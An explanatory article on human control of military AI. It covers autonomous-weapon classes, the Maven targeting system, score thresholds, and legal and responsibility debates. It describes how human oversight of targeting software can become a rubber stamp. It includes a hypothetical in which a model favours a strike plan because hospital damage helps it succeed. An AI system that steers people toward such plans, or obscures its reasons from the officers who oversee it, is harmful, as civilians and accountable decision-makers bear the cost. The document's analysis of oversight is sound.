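# Human-in-the-loop and fully autonomous weapons: what human control of military AI decision-support systems is supposed to guarantee

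## What "in the loop", "on the loop" and "fully autonomous" mean

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) both inside weapons and in the staff work that comes before an attack. Some weapons, once launched, use software to find and strike a target without anyone approving the individual strike. Specialists call these autonomous weapon systems, and campaigners call them killer robots. Other software, separate from any weapon, sifts intelligence and recommends targets to officers, who decide whether to attack. When Bloomberg asked the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, about AI in targeting in June 2026, an official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" (Bloomberg report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*).

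That reply assumes a clear line between a weapon that attacks on its own and software that only advises a person, who has the final authority. Lawyers, philosophers, engineers and soldiers disagree about how much that authority guarantees. Their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing the terms, which are inconsistent because military officials, academics and campaigners classify these systems differently.

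### Selecting and engaging a target

Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what it does after a person activates it, the Turkish news outlet Anews explained in a report on treaty talks in Geneva. An autonomous weapon need not look like a robot or use AI. Selecting a target means identifying a particular object, person or group for attack, and engaging it means carrying out the attack. The human operator of a remotely operated drone can make both decisions. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, using sensor data and a description of the target that people supplied beforehand, and its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where.

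Selecting a target lawfully takes more than recognising it. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, imposes three rules on attackers:

- **Distinction.** Attackers must tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at the military ones.
- **Proportionality.** Attackers may not go ahead if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they expect to gain.
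- **Precautions.** Attackers must do what is feasible to spare civilians, for instance by checking that the target is what they believe it to be, and by calling off the strike if it is not.

These rules already apply to autonomous weapons, but a person has to apply them earlier. An officer who approves a strike on one building can weigh the harm to the people around it. But if the weapon will choose targets from whatever it finds over the next hour, the officer has to make that judgement before launch, about targets and surroundings that nobody has yet seen.

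### In, on and off the loop

In the weapons debate, the "loop" is the sequence of finding, choosing and attacking a target. The word comes from engineering. In Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen trace "in the loop" to systems that required a human who could halt them, and they complain that policymakers adopted "on the loop" to move people further from the machine.

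With a human in the loop, the system can attack only targets that a person has selected or approved. With a human on the loop, the system can attack by itself while a person supervises and can stop it, so the attack goes ahead if that person does nothing. With a human off the loop, nobody supervises the system. "Fully autonomous" properly means this unsupervised case, although many writers use it for any weapon that can attack without approval.

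American targeting doctrine uses slightly different wording. According to NDTV, the edition that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 describes in-the-loop systems as ones in which "a human initiates actions", in contrast to systems where the AI initiates and a human monitors. An officer who agrees to a target that software proposed has approved the attack, but the software arguably initiated it.

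### The Pentagon's three classes

The official American classification is in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a further revision. The central definition barely changed between 2012 and 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Pentagon dropped the word "human" before "operator" but defined an operator as a person.

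The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon designed to let an operator step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

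In Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Noah Tan matches the first two loop terms to these classes but warns that the match is rough. The comparison below adds the unsupervised case.

| Position of the person | Who selects the target | If the person does nothing | Pentagon class |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A person selects or approves it | No attack | Semi-autonomous |
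| On the loop | The weapon | The attack goes ahead | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Off the loop | The weapon | Nobody is supervising, and the attack goes ahead | Autonomous, without supervision |

A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, alert an operator to them, time the shot and steer itself to impact, as long as the operator decides what to attack. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 worked roughly this way. The Switchblade is a loitering munition, a small drone that can wait in the air before it dives onto a target and explodes. The operator flew it and chose the target, and the guidance system could then pursue that target even if the radio link failed.

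The Department of Defense also counts some homing missiles that lock on only after launch as semi-autonomous, even though the seeker finds the target without an operator directing it. They qualify because crews follow firing procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target is in the seeker's field of view when the seeker switches on.

A weapon's class determines how much scrutiny it gets. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the directive's senior review, as are certain operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or vessels and fire only at objects, not people. Most other autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives the requirement for urgent military need. Every class must also allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that varies with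 context.

### Harpy, V2U and Altius

The Harpy is an Israeli drone that, from the early 1990s, could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters. It counts as an autonomous weapon because the crew decides to attack radars but the drone selects which ones. Nor can the crew claim to have selected "the enemy's radars" as a group, because under the directive a general class or type of target is not a specific target group. Just Security also classifies the Harpy as autonomous, though only "arguably". Whether it is on or off the loop depends on whether anyone can call it back. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic uses the Harpy in her case against the human-in-the-loop ideal.

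Russia's V2U drone is harder to classify, partly because most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, the country it is used against. Ukraine's military intelligence service published its findings in June 2025. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the service as saying that the drone's key feature is an "ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". If that is right, the V2U is an autonomous weapon.

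Accounts conflict on whether anyone supervises the V2U. John Hardie, in Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), reported that the drone has a mobile broadband link, with a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider, through which an operator can fly it manually. Cranny-Evans (2025) likewise wrote that an operator can guide it onto a target remotely. But *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, cites Ukrainian analysis of intercepted V2Us that found no parts for operator control, and concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. Both findings could be correct, since Russia seems to have altered the design over time and the analysts may have examined different versions.

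The drone's class therefore depends on the mode it is used in. When an operator steers the drone onto a target, a human is in the loop. When the drone searches by itself and an operator watches with the means to abort, the human is on the loop. A V2U with no link to an operator is fully autonomous. Some of the disagreement is also about definitions. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia has come closest with the V2U. By this they mean a drone that is given a goal and works out everything else, including its route and method of attack. The Pentagon's test is easier to meet because a weapon only has to select and engage a target by itself.

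One reported attack bears directly on the rule of distinction. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected recovered V2Us, said that seven of the drones struck the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025, apparently aiming at vehicles near a parcel depot and people in a nearby market. Hardie wrote in Long War Journal that if the targets were civilian and the drones identified them unaided, the software may have been unable to tell civilian targets from military ones, or its developers may have set it to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets because troops on both sides drive them. Better recognition software might fix the first problem, but it would not fix a target list that is too broad. Cranny-Evans thought it unclear what the developers had trained the drone to attack.

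The Altius 600 and 700, drones from the American company Anduril, have similar capabilities but belong to a different class. They can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group, and an Altius can reportedly run a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed the drone as having an "operator on the loop". But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, an operator must make the final decision once the drone has found a possible target. That puts the human in the loop and makes the Altius, as its users operate it, semi-autonomous. The evidence is thin because it is a manufacturer's account of its own product, reported second hand.

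The Altius is semi-autonomous because of its operating procedure and a design choice, and an army could change both without building a new drone. The class therefore depends on policy as well as engineering, and the Department of Defense's definitions reflect this. They define an autonomous weapon as one that "can" attack without further intervention, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended" to attack only what an operator has selected. A drone that can attack unaided, but whose owner intends to use it only with approval, fits the wording of both. The directive's review rules resolve this by intended use. A weapon with an intended autonomous mode needs senior review unless an exemption covers it, a weapon without one does not, and commanders need specific approval to move a weapon outside its exemption.

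This makes the class of a weapon difficult to check from outside. The Turkish firm STM says a human operator carries out the precision strikes of its Kargu-2 drone. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone's possible use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, with no data link between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous there, which STM disputes. Taking a Kargu-2 apart would show what it can do, but not how the unit in Libya had set it to operate.

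### When an approved target group scatters

The boundary of the semi-autonomous class is imprecise, because an operator may select a group of targets and leave the weapon to choose among them. The Department of Defense describes a "specific target group" as a discrete one, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. The term does not cover tanks in general or every tank of a given model.

Just Security describes a case that is hard to classify under this definition. Aerial reconnaissance finds a tank formation, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to strike it. A person has selected a specific target group, so the drones seem semi-autonomous. But by the time they arrive, the tanks have split up to seek cover. The question is whether the drones may now search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

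One can argue that the drones may search for the tanks, because they are the same tanks the commander approved for attack, and driving behind a wood does not cancel the approval. But they were a discrete group only because they were standing together. Unless the drones can recognise individual vehicles, they will in practice attack any suitable tank inside the search area, including one that arrived after the commander gave the order. The target then becomes "any tank in this area", which is a type of target, and the directive rules out types. Tan thinks such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgement. He finds it unclear whether anyone could hold the commander responsible, based on the original approval, if the drones then violated the law of war.

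The directive requires a weapon to stop or obtain new operator input if it cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. This safeguard is only partial, because whether scattering takes the attack outside those limits depends on what the commander had in mind, and the commander may never have spelled that out. The Department of Defense's 2012 version had a further rule, missing from the 2023 text, that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost communications, it must not attack targets that an authorised operator had not previously selected. Even that rule would not have settled the dispute over whether each scattered tank counts as previously selected.

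### Decision-support systems

A decision-support system is software that informs a person's decision with an analysis, a prediction or a recommendation, and does not itself release a weapon. The Soviet missile-warning system of 1983 fits this definition. It reported an incoming nuclear attack to the duty officer Stanislav Petrov, whose job was to judge such reports and alert the leadership. He correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. Leins and Kaspersen of the Carnegie Council call Petrov a human in the loop. The phrase therefore covers people who work with advisory software as well as people who operate weapons.

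The Pentagon's three definitions all describe weapon systems, and the Department of Defense excludes from the directive any autonomous or semi-autonomous system that is not a weapon system. The directive does not mention decision-support software by name, but it is fairly safe to infer from this scope that such software is excluded. The directive lists finding possible targets and cueing them to an operator among the functions a semi-autonomous weapon may perform. A drone that performs these functions on board must meet the directive's requirements for testing and for a display that operators can readily understand, but a program that performs them on a computer at headquarters apparently does not have to, at least under this directive.

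To close that gap, Bondar and Mande argue in CSIS's paper that the Pentagon's definition already depends on the human's role in targeting, not on hardware. They say software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs drones should therefore count as an autonomous weapon once it can select and engage targets without an operator. They would go further and cover any military software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which might include programs that only make recommendations. Just Security asks only that the Pentagon say where AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders belong, because this is currently unclear.

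The narrower part of the CSIS proposal is hard to reject on the directive's own logic. If a program picks a target and passes it to a drone, but an officer must approve the target before the drone attacks, the program counts as decision support. If the army removes only the approval step, the program and the drone together select and engage targets without an operator, even though the program picks them the same way as before.

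## How a decision-support system turns data into a recommended target

A program at headquarters reaches its recommendation in steps, most of which are finished before an officer looks at the screen. These steps are part of what armed forces call the targeting cycle. National doctrines divide the cycle differently. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several doctrines into four phases. Commanders set goals; their staffs identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack; forces carry out the mission; and staffs assess the result. In practice the phases overlap, and staffs often go back a step.

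Software can help in any of these phases, though Blanchard and Bruun consider its use for setting goals mostly an aspiration so far. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, likewise found few details about strategic uses. Most reported cases were at the lower levels of command, where staffs can use the software to detect, validate, nominate and prioritise targets.

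Armed forces have used decision-support software for decades. The older kind follows fixed rules and always gives the same output for the same input, for example when it calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The newer kind learns statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and people often cannot trace how it reached its output. Nadibaidze and her colleagues keep the usual name for these systems but distrust the word "support", because it implies that the software strengthens the person's role, while they write that in many cases the software appears to weaken that role.

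The Pentagon's flagship system of the newer kind is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 effort to find objects in drone footage. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* pieces together how it works from official demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents. A senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) said more than 100,000 people used it by September 2026, about twice as many as in January.

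To see what happens at each step, imagine a truck that carries a missile launcher and stands beside a warehouse.

### From sensor data to a labelled truck

The process starts with satellite images, drone video, radar, infrared, intercepted communications and location data. US Central Command, which oversees operations in the Middle East, fed Maven from 179 sources in 2024, according to reporting by Katrina Manson that CSIS cites. People decide where to point the sensors, so the system has no data on a launcher in an unwatched valley. An old image can mislead as badly as a missing one, for instance if it shows a warehouse that has since become a shelter.

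A computer-vision model then detects and classifies an object in the image. Developers train such models on millions of labelled images, and Maven outlines each possible target in yellow on the user's screen, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. An analyst reviews the label. The model may have mistaken a crane truck for a launcher, or missed a real launcher under a net. Blanchard and Bruun warn that AI tends to fail in settings unlike those it was designed for, and that users can struggle to predict or even notice these failures.

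The analyst is better placed to catch the crane truck than the hidden launcher, because the truck has a yellow box around it and nothing marks the launcher. Analysts also could not recheck everything the model ignored. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

The fusion step combines the labelled truck with other intelligence, such as a radio intercept from the same area, and puts the result on a shared map. Analysts used to do this by hand across unconnected systems, sometimes with printouts. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" of those systems, the Pentagon's AI chief said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, estimated that staff once spent 97 per cent of their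 time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

Under the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026, AI is expected to corroborate data by comparing it across several platforms, NDTV reported. This helps only if the sources are independent and describe the same object. Two reports that repeat the same informant are one piece of evidence, even if they appear separately on the map, and a radio signal attributed to one vehicle may come from another.

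A former chief technology officer for Maven told Manson that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. Maven has relied on Anthropic's model Claude, but the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in 2026 over limits on the model's use. CSIS said it was unclear which rival models would become available in Maven. A new model might connect the same detections differently, and users might see no change in the map's design.

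### Moving the threshold

A program can score each possible target by how closely the data match the description it is given. It can score people as well as vehicles. Israel's Lavender system scored tens of thousands of Palestinian men, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. Possible targets whose scores reach a set threshold go on the list of nominations. CSIS and Tom's Hardware describe Maven's yellow boxes but do not give the score, if there is one, at which a box appears.

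Suppose a program scores 1,000 vehicles in a province. Fifty of them are launchers, and the scores fall as follows.

| Score | Launchers | Other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and above | 20 | 5 |
| 0.80 to 0.89 | 12 | 18 |
| 0.70 to 0.79 | 8 | 47 |
| Below 0.70 | 10 | 880 |

With the threshold at 0.90, the program nominates 25 vehicles, and 5 of them are not launchers. At 0.80 it nominates 55, including 23 mistakes. At 0.70 it nominates 110, including 70 mistakes. With the same sensor data, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 doubles the number of launchers on the list and multiplies the mistakes by fourteen.

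A lower threshold also leaves less time to check each nomination. An officer with five hours can spend twelve minutes on each of 25 nominations but less than three on each of 110, and most of the 110 are wrong. But at a strict threshold of 0.90, the program fails to nominate 30 launchers, some of which may later fire.

A score of 0.90 does not necessarily mean a 90 per cent chance of being right. In the example, 80 per cent of the vehicles that score at least 0.90 are launchers. In a province with only 5 launchers and the same other traffic, the system would flag about 2 launchers at that threshold and still flag 5 other vehicles by mistake. A threshold that passed its tests in one place can therefore fail in another, even if the model works the same way in both.

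### The order of the list and the options left out

Ranking puts the nominated targets in order, ideally by the commander's priorities. CSIS does not explain how Maven orders targets. Blanchard and Bruun observe that software that prioritises targets influences which ones its users see and focus on. If the officer with 110 nominations has time for only thirty, the order of the list determines which eighty nobody examines. A list that starts with the surest identifications will have a different top thirty from one that starts with the launchers most likely to fire.

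Maven's pairing of targets with weapons is better documented. A recommendation algorithm uses data on the target and nearby forces to propose which force should strike and with what munition. Users can compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. In the war with Iran, Maven also generated courses of action that included the direction of attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. In a Pentagon demonstration quoted in Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*, an official moves a detection into the targeting workflow with just three clicks ("left click, right click, left click").

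For the truck beside the warehouse, such a program might list a nearby jet with a large bomb, a drone twenty minutes away with a smaller missile, and artillery. An officer could pick the drone to spare the warehouse. But the safest course might be to wait until the truck drives into open country, and a program that ranks weapons will not list waiting unless its designers added it. An experienced officer may think of waiting anyway, but someone in a hurry may consider only the three strikes.

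On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced AI agents that will prepare options of this kind. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders "within seconds". The project builds on Palantir's work for Maven and on software from a newer company, Lumbra. It is meant to embed agents in command systems such as Maven, as Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reported in May.

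The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". That is probably correct under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, provided a commander chooses each target. But the agents select what the commander will consider, and they can do so before anyone asks a question. There is little evidence yet by which to judge them. The Pentagon's digital and AI office, the CDAO, plans to carry out the project in phases and deploy the initial targeting agents within the first year.

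### Civilian harm, legal check and approval

Staffs also have to estimate how many civilians each option would endanger. They need to know the weapon's effects, the surrounding buildings and who is likely to be inside at the time of the strike. They then give the commander a figure or a level of risk. Blanchard and Bruun report that some commentators think AI could improve these estimates by mapping critical infrastructure.

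Maven can show civilian populations and no-strike zones on the same map as the target, but only if they are in its data. If a clinic opened in the warehouse last month and nobody recorded it, the map shows no blue outline, and the clinic looks the same as a warehouse that analysts have checked and found empty. NDTV reported that targeting experts hope for an automatic check against public sites such as Google Maps that would flag anomalies for a person to review. This could catch a school that is missing from military records, but not an unmarked shelter.

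The commander, often with a lawyer's advice, must then judge whether the attack meets the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Software is entering this step too: Nadibaidze and colleagues list assessing the lawfulness of targets among its possible uses, and Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that has advertised a chatbot, supposedly trained on military doctrine and IHL, to help choose munitions. Even a careful legal check depends on the earlier steps. If the estimate wrongly puts nobody in the warehouse, a lawyer can apply the proportionality rule correctly and still approve a strike that kills a clinic's patients.

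An operator may be able to approve a target with a click. Operators approve or disapprove targets in a part of Maven called Target Workbench, according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reported for the defence publisher Janes that users can automate parts of Palantir's platform so that once a person approves a target, the system connects sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on through a phone or tablet.

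A contributor to War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, predicts that people who become the bottleneck in such fast systems will bundle decisions, defer too much to the AI or change its settings without permission. In the example above, an officer with a backlog of 110 nominations could cut it to 25 by raising the threshold to 0.90, but 20 real launchers would also drop off the list.

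Once the strike is ordered, the user can follow it through the same sensors. The truck may have left, or a bus may have stopped beside it, so someone has to keep watching and be able to call off the attack. After the strike, staff assess the damage, sometimes with AI. If they use the same model that mistook a crane truck for a launcher, it may classify the wreck as a destroyed launcher, and the strike would then be wrongly recorded as a success.

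### The munitions factory and the hospital

The errors described so far each involved a false or missing fact that somebody could in principle have found, but a recommendation can also mislead when every fact on the screen is true. Maoz (2026) argued in MIT Technology Review that people's ability to intervene in a war based on AI is an illusion, because we do not fully understand how AI works inside. The essay's example involves a munitions factory and a hospital.

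Suppose the software recommends bombing a storage building at a factory and gives the plan a high chance of success. The officer approves because the building is a military target and the strike seems likely to destroy it. But the model may have rated the plan highly because the explosion would also damage a nearby hospital, drawing rescuers there while the factory burned down. The officer would then have checked the target without knowing why the plan was expected to work.

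A separate estimate of civilian harm should reveal the danger to the hospital, if the hospital is on the map and the estimate covers secondary explosions. It would not show that the model had counted the damage as an advantage. This matters legally as well as morally, because the proportionality rule deals with civilian harm that is incidental to an attack on a military target, whereas this plan uses the harm.

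The problem affects some parts of Maven more than others. People can check a ranking of aircraft by distance and fuel with a calculator, but they can't check a course of action drafted by a language model, or the output of a model that has learned for itself which plans succeed, that way. Such a model may produce a fluent explanation, but a plausible reason for a recommendation need not be what produced it. The Carnegie Endowment calls a clear-looking result that hides the AI's opacity "manufactured clarity."

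### What the figures on staff and speed measure

The best-known staffing figure comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven. According to an assessment of the corps quoted by CSIS, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff.

Claims about speed vary more. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the work in his demonstration had once taken hours, according to tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, a Croatian account of a Reuters report. Hvylya wrote that a cell can now go from detection to strike within minutes. *AI at War* (2026), an AFP explainer carried by Newsmax, reports that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has spoken of a system that cuts the process from hours to seconds. An unnamed official told Manson that language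 models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to a second-hand report in Tom's Hardware. According to Harper, Stanley credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, an average of about 340 a day.

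Most of these claims come from the Pentagon, which buys Maven, or from Palantir, which sells it. Both declined to comment to AFP on how it had performed against Iran. Wide use also doesn't prove that Maven performs well. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) cites sources who said the Pentagon had disclosed little to show that Maven's command-and-control functions had moved beyond fragmented deployments. Most importantly, the figures measure output, not how many recommendations were correct. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement, but it gives no error rate to support this.

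Faster data gathering could improve judgement. If Cukor's estimate is roughly right, even a modest saving on the 97 per cent would give staffs far more time to examine each target. They could also use that time to process more targets, or do the same work with fewer people. If a cell of 20 did nothing but review recommendations and received 1,000 an hour, each would get 72 seconds of one person's time. The two figures come from different settings, so this calculation does not measure actual practice, but it shows that a small staff could not use Maven's full claimed output and examine every recommendation closely.

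### How the risks compare with those of autonomous weapons

Blanchard and Bruun find that autonomous weapons and decision-support systems share the technical weaknesses of AI: opaque models, poor battlefield data, enemy manipulation, unfamiliar surroundings, and biases that affect people differently by gender or race. With both, it can also be hard to establish who is responsible for an error, because designers, commanders and users all influence the result. They differ mainly in how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon can attack a misidentified truck itself, while a decision-support system can recommend the truck as a target to an officer who trusts the recommendation and attacks.

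| | Autonomous weapon | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the targeting cycle | Carrying out the mission | Potentially every phase |
| Effect of a false identification | The weapon attacks unless something stops it | Harm follows if a person accepts the output and acts on it |
| Role in legal judgements | People make them before activating the weapon | People use the output to make them |
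| Main concern about the user | Failing to foresee what the weapon will do | Relying too much on the output |
| Legal review as a new weapon | Clearly required | Unclear |

The main advantage of a decision-support system is that a person must act on its output and so has a chance to catch an error. But the system also supplies the information the person needs to catch it. It shapes a commander's picture of the battlefield, partly on purpose, since its job is to filter out detail. An autonomous weapon usually has not done this before launch, though the commander may still misjudge what it will do. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite other evidence, makes the system's influence more dangerous. So does speed, because forces can carry out more attacks before better information arrives.

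Safeguards for autonomous weapons and decision-support systems therefore differ. Designers can limit an autonomous weapon to certain types of target, a set area and a set time, and give an operator the means to stop it. These limits do little to protect against a bad recommendation. Blanchard and Bruun argue that safeguards for decision-support systems must focus on users' ability to challenge, correct or disregard what the system tells them. An additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires legal reviews of new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but it is unclear how far, if at all, this requirement covers decision-support systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that it should cover those built into weapon platforms and those that influence how forces use weapons.

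As with Russia's V2U drone, whether a machine counts as a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon can depend on the mode in which it is used. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages targets by itself. Blanchard and Bruun warn that an operator who passively approves recommendations turns a decision-support system into an autonomous weapon in practice. Such a system still differs slightly from an autonomous weapon, because an officer who becomes suspicious can stop the strike by withholding approval.

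## What human control is supposed to guarantee

An officer has formal authority over a strike when rules or procedure give them the right to approve or refuse it. Lawyers, philosophers and humanitarian organisations value that right because they expect four things from it: a lawful judgement about the attack, someone to hold responsible afterwards, respect for the dignity of the people attacked, and fewer mistakes. Each expectation rests on a separate argument, which depends on assumptions about what the officer knows and can do.

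### What "human-centred" means

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral organisation with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people in war, wants a "human-centred approach" to military AI. Its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* describes two sides of this approach: attention to the people whom military AI may affect, and attention to the duties of the people who use it or order its use. The approach is therefore broader than making software easy to use or having a person press the last button.

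The approach allows a good deal of software, but the ICRC objects to software that takes over the decision. Some armed forces already use computers to estimate how many civilians an attack will harm, and the ICRC accepts these estimates as one source of information among several. It would also like armies to build tools specifically to protect civilians, such as software that recognises protected emblems or warns troops that civilians are near.

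The ICRC also thinks that a person's presence is not enough. In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019), which first set out the approach, it listed reasons why human control may fail: the person may not know what state the system is in, may have too little time to intervene, or may trust the output too much. It also warned of a "moral buffer", the risk that people shift responsibility for their decisions onto the machine.

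The ICRC's comments on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, set out four conditions for a person to do more than rubber-stamp a system's recommendation. The person must have suitable information, including a second source to check the output against. They must also understand the system's limits well enough to challenge it, have time to deliberate, and be free in practice to disregard the recommendation. Someone who meets all four conditions has effective control, meaning they can actually change the outcome for good reasons.

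### Lawful judgement

The legal argument for human control rests on two claims, and critics often dispute only one of them. The first is about who has the duty. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions bind the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and the ICRC holds that they cannot transfer this responsibility to a machine. The second is that applying the rules requires judgement about the circumstances of a particular attack, which software cannot supply.

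Proportionality illustrates the second claim best. If the warehouse beside the truck with the missile launcher now held a clinic, software might estimate both the chance of destroying the launcher and the number of patients a strike would kill, say three. Somebody would still have to decide whether three deaths would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire on a city also brings a greater advantage than destroying one that has broken down and run out of missiles. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would conclude from the information available at the time, and reasonable commanders may disagree.

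If an army programmed a fixed limit, say two expected civilian deaths per launcher, whoever picked the number would be judging every launcher in advance, including any that are broken. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, argues that heavy reliance on computational models may displace the judgement that proportionality requires and make civilian harm seem normal.

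The case for machines is stronger on distinction. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller points out that distinction usually depends on visible signs. A soldier in enemy uniform is a lawful target whatever he intends, unless he is, for example, surrendering or wounded, and software may come to recognise uniforms as well as people do. Heller accepts that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns, but he thinks critics treat these cases as if they were typical.

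Heller also disputes that a lawful or ethical attack requires someone to have a specific target in mind. The ICRC had argued that the user of an autonomous weapon does not apply their intent to each attack, because they do not know exactly what the weapon will hit, where or when. Heller replies that requiring a specific target would rule out much of ordinary warfare. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range, and troops have long fired into areas where they only suspect an enemy.

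His examples show that people can make some targeting judgements in advance and about a class of targets. They are most convincing where civilians are absent, as they usually are around a submerged submarine, and least convincing where civilians are likely to be nearby, as at a clinic. They don't weaken the claim about duty, because the commander who orders a torpedo's launch has to decide whether that attack is lawful, however well the torpedo recognises submarines.

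An officer who reviews a decision-support system's recommendation has a particular target on the screen. This is an advantage only if the officer judges the attack. Holland Michel warns that a system which merges several steps into one output can leave the user to decide only whether to trust the system. According to the ICRC, anyone who bases a legal assessment on one system's output alone is unlikely to have met the duty to consider all available information.

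The legal argument therefore holds only if the officer can find out that the clinic is there, knows what the casualty estimate leaves out, has time to look for a safer option, and is free to wait for the truck to move.

### Someone to hold responsible

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked whom we should blame if an autonomous weapon did something that we would call a war crime if a soldier did it. His argument starts from a condition for fighting a just war, that someone can be justly held responsible for the deaths that occur in it. He then considers three candidates and rejects each of them:

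- The designers built a machine to make its own choices, and may have warned the army that it would sometimes choose badly.
- The commanding officer ordered its use but did not choose the target and could not control the choice.
- The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it in any meaningful sense.

If nobody can fairly take the blame for what a weapon does, using it is wrong. Philosophers call the absence of such a person the responsibility gap, a term that Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, credit to Andreas Matthias, who used it in 2004. They agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in war but think he overlooked a solution, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A person of high enough standing could agree beforehand to answer for whatever the machine does. A general who had agreed to this might well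 be more careful about deploying it. But agreeing to be punished for a killing is different from being to blame for it, and Sparrow's condition seems to require someone who is to blame.

Heller thinks the responsibility gap is much smaller than Sparrow supposes, because a weapon carries out targeting rules that people gave it, and those people can answer for them. This argument works for a simple weapon like the Harpy, whose crew knows it will attack radars, but less well for one controlled by a learned model whose behaviour its makers cannot fully predict. Even then, a commander who knew the weapon was unpredictable and launched it near civilians anyway may be to blame for recklessness. The gap is widest where everyone took reasonable care and the weapon still did something no one foresaw.

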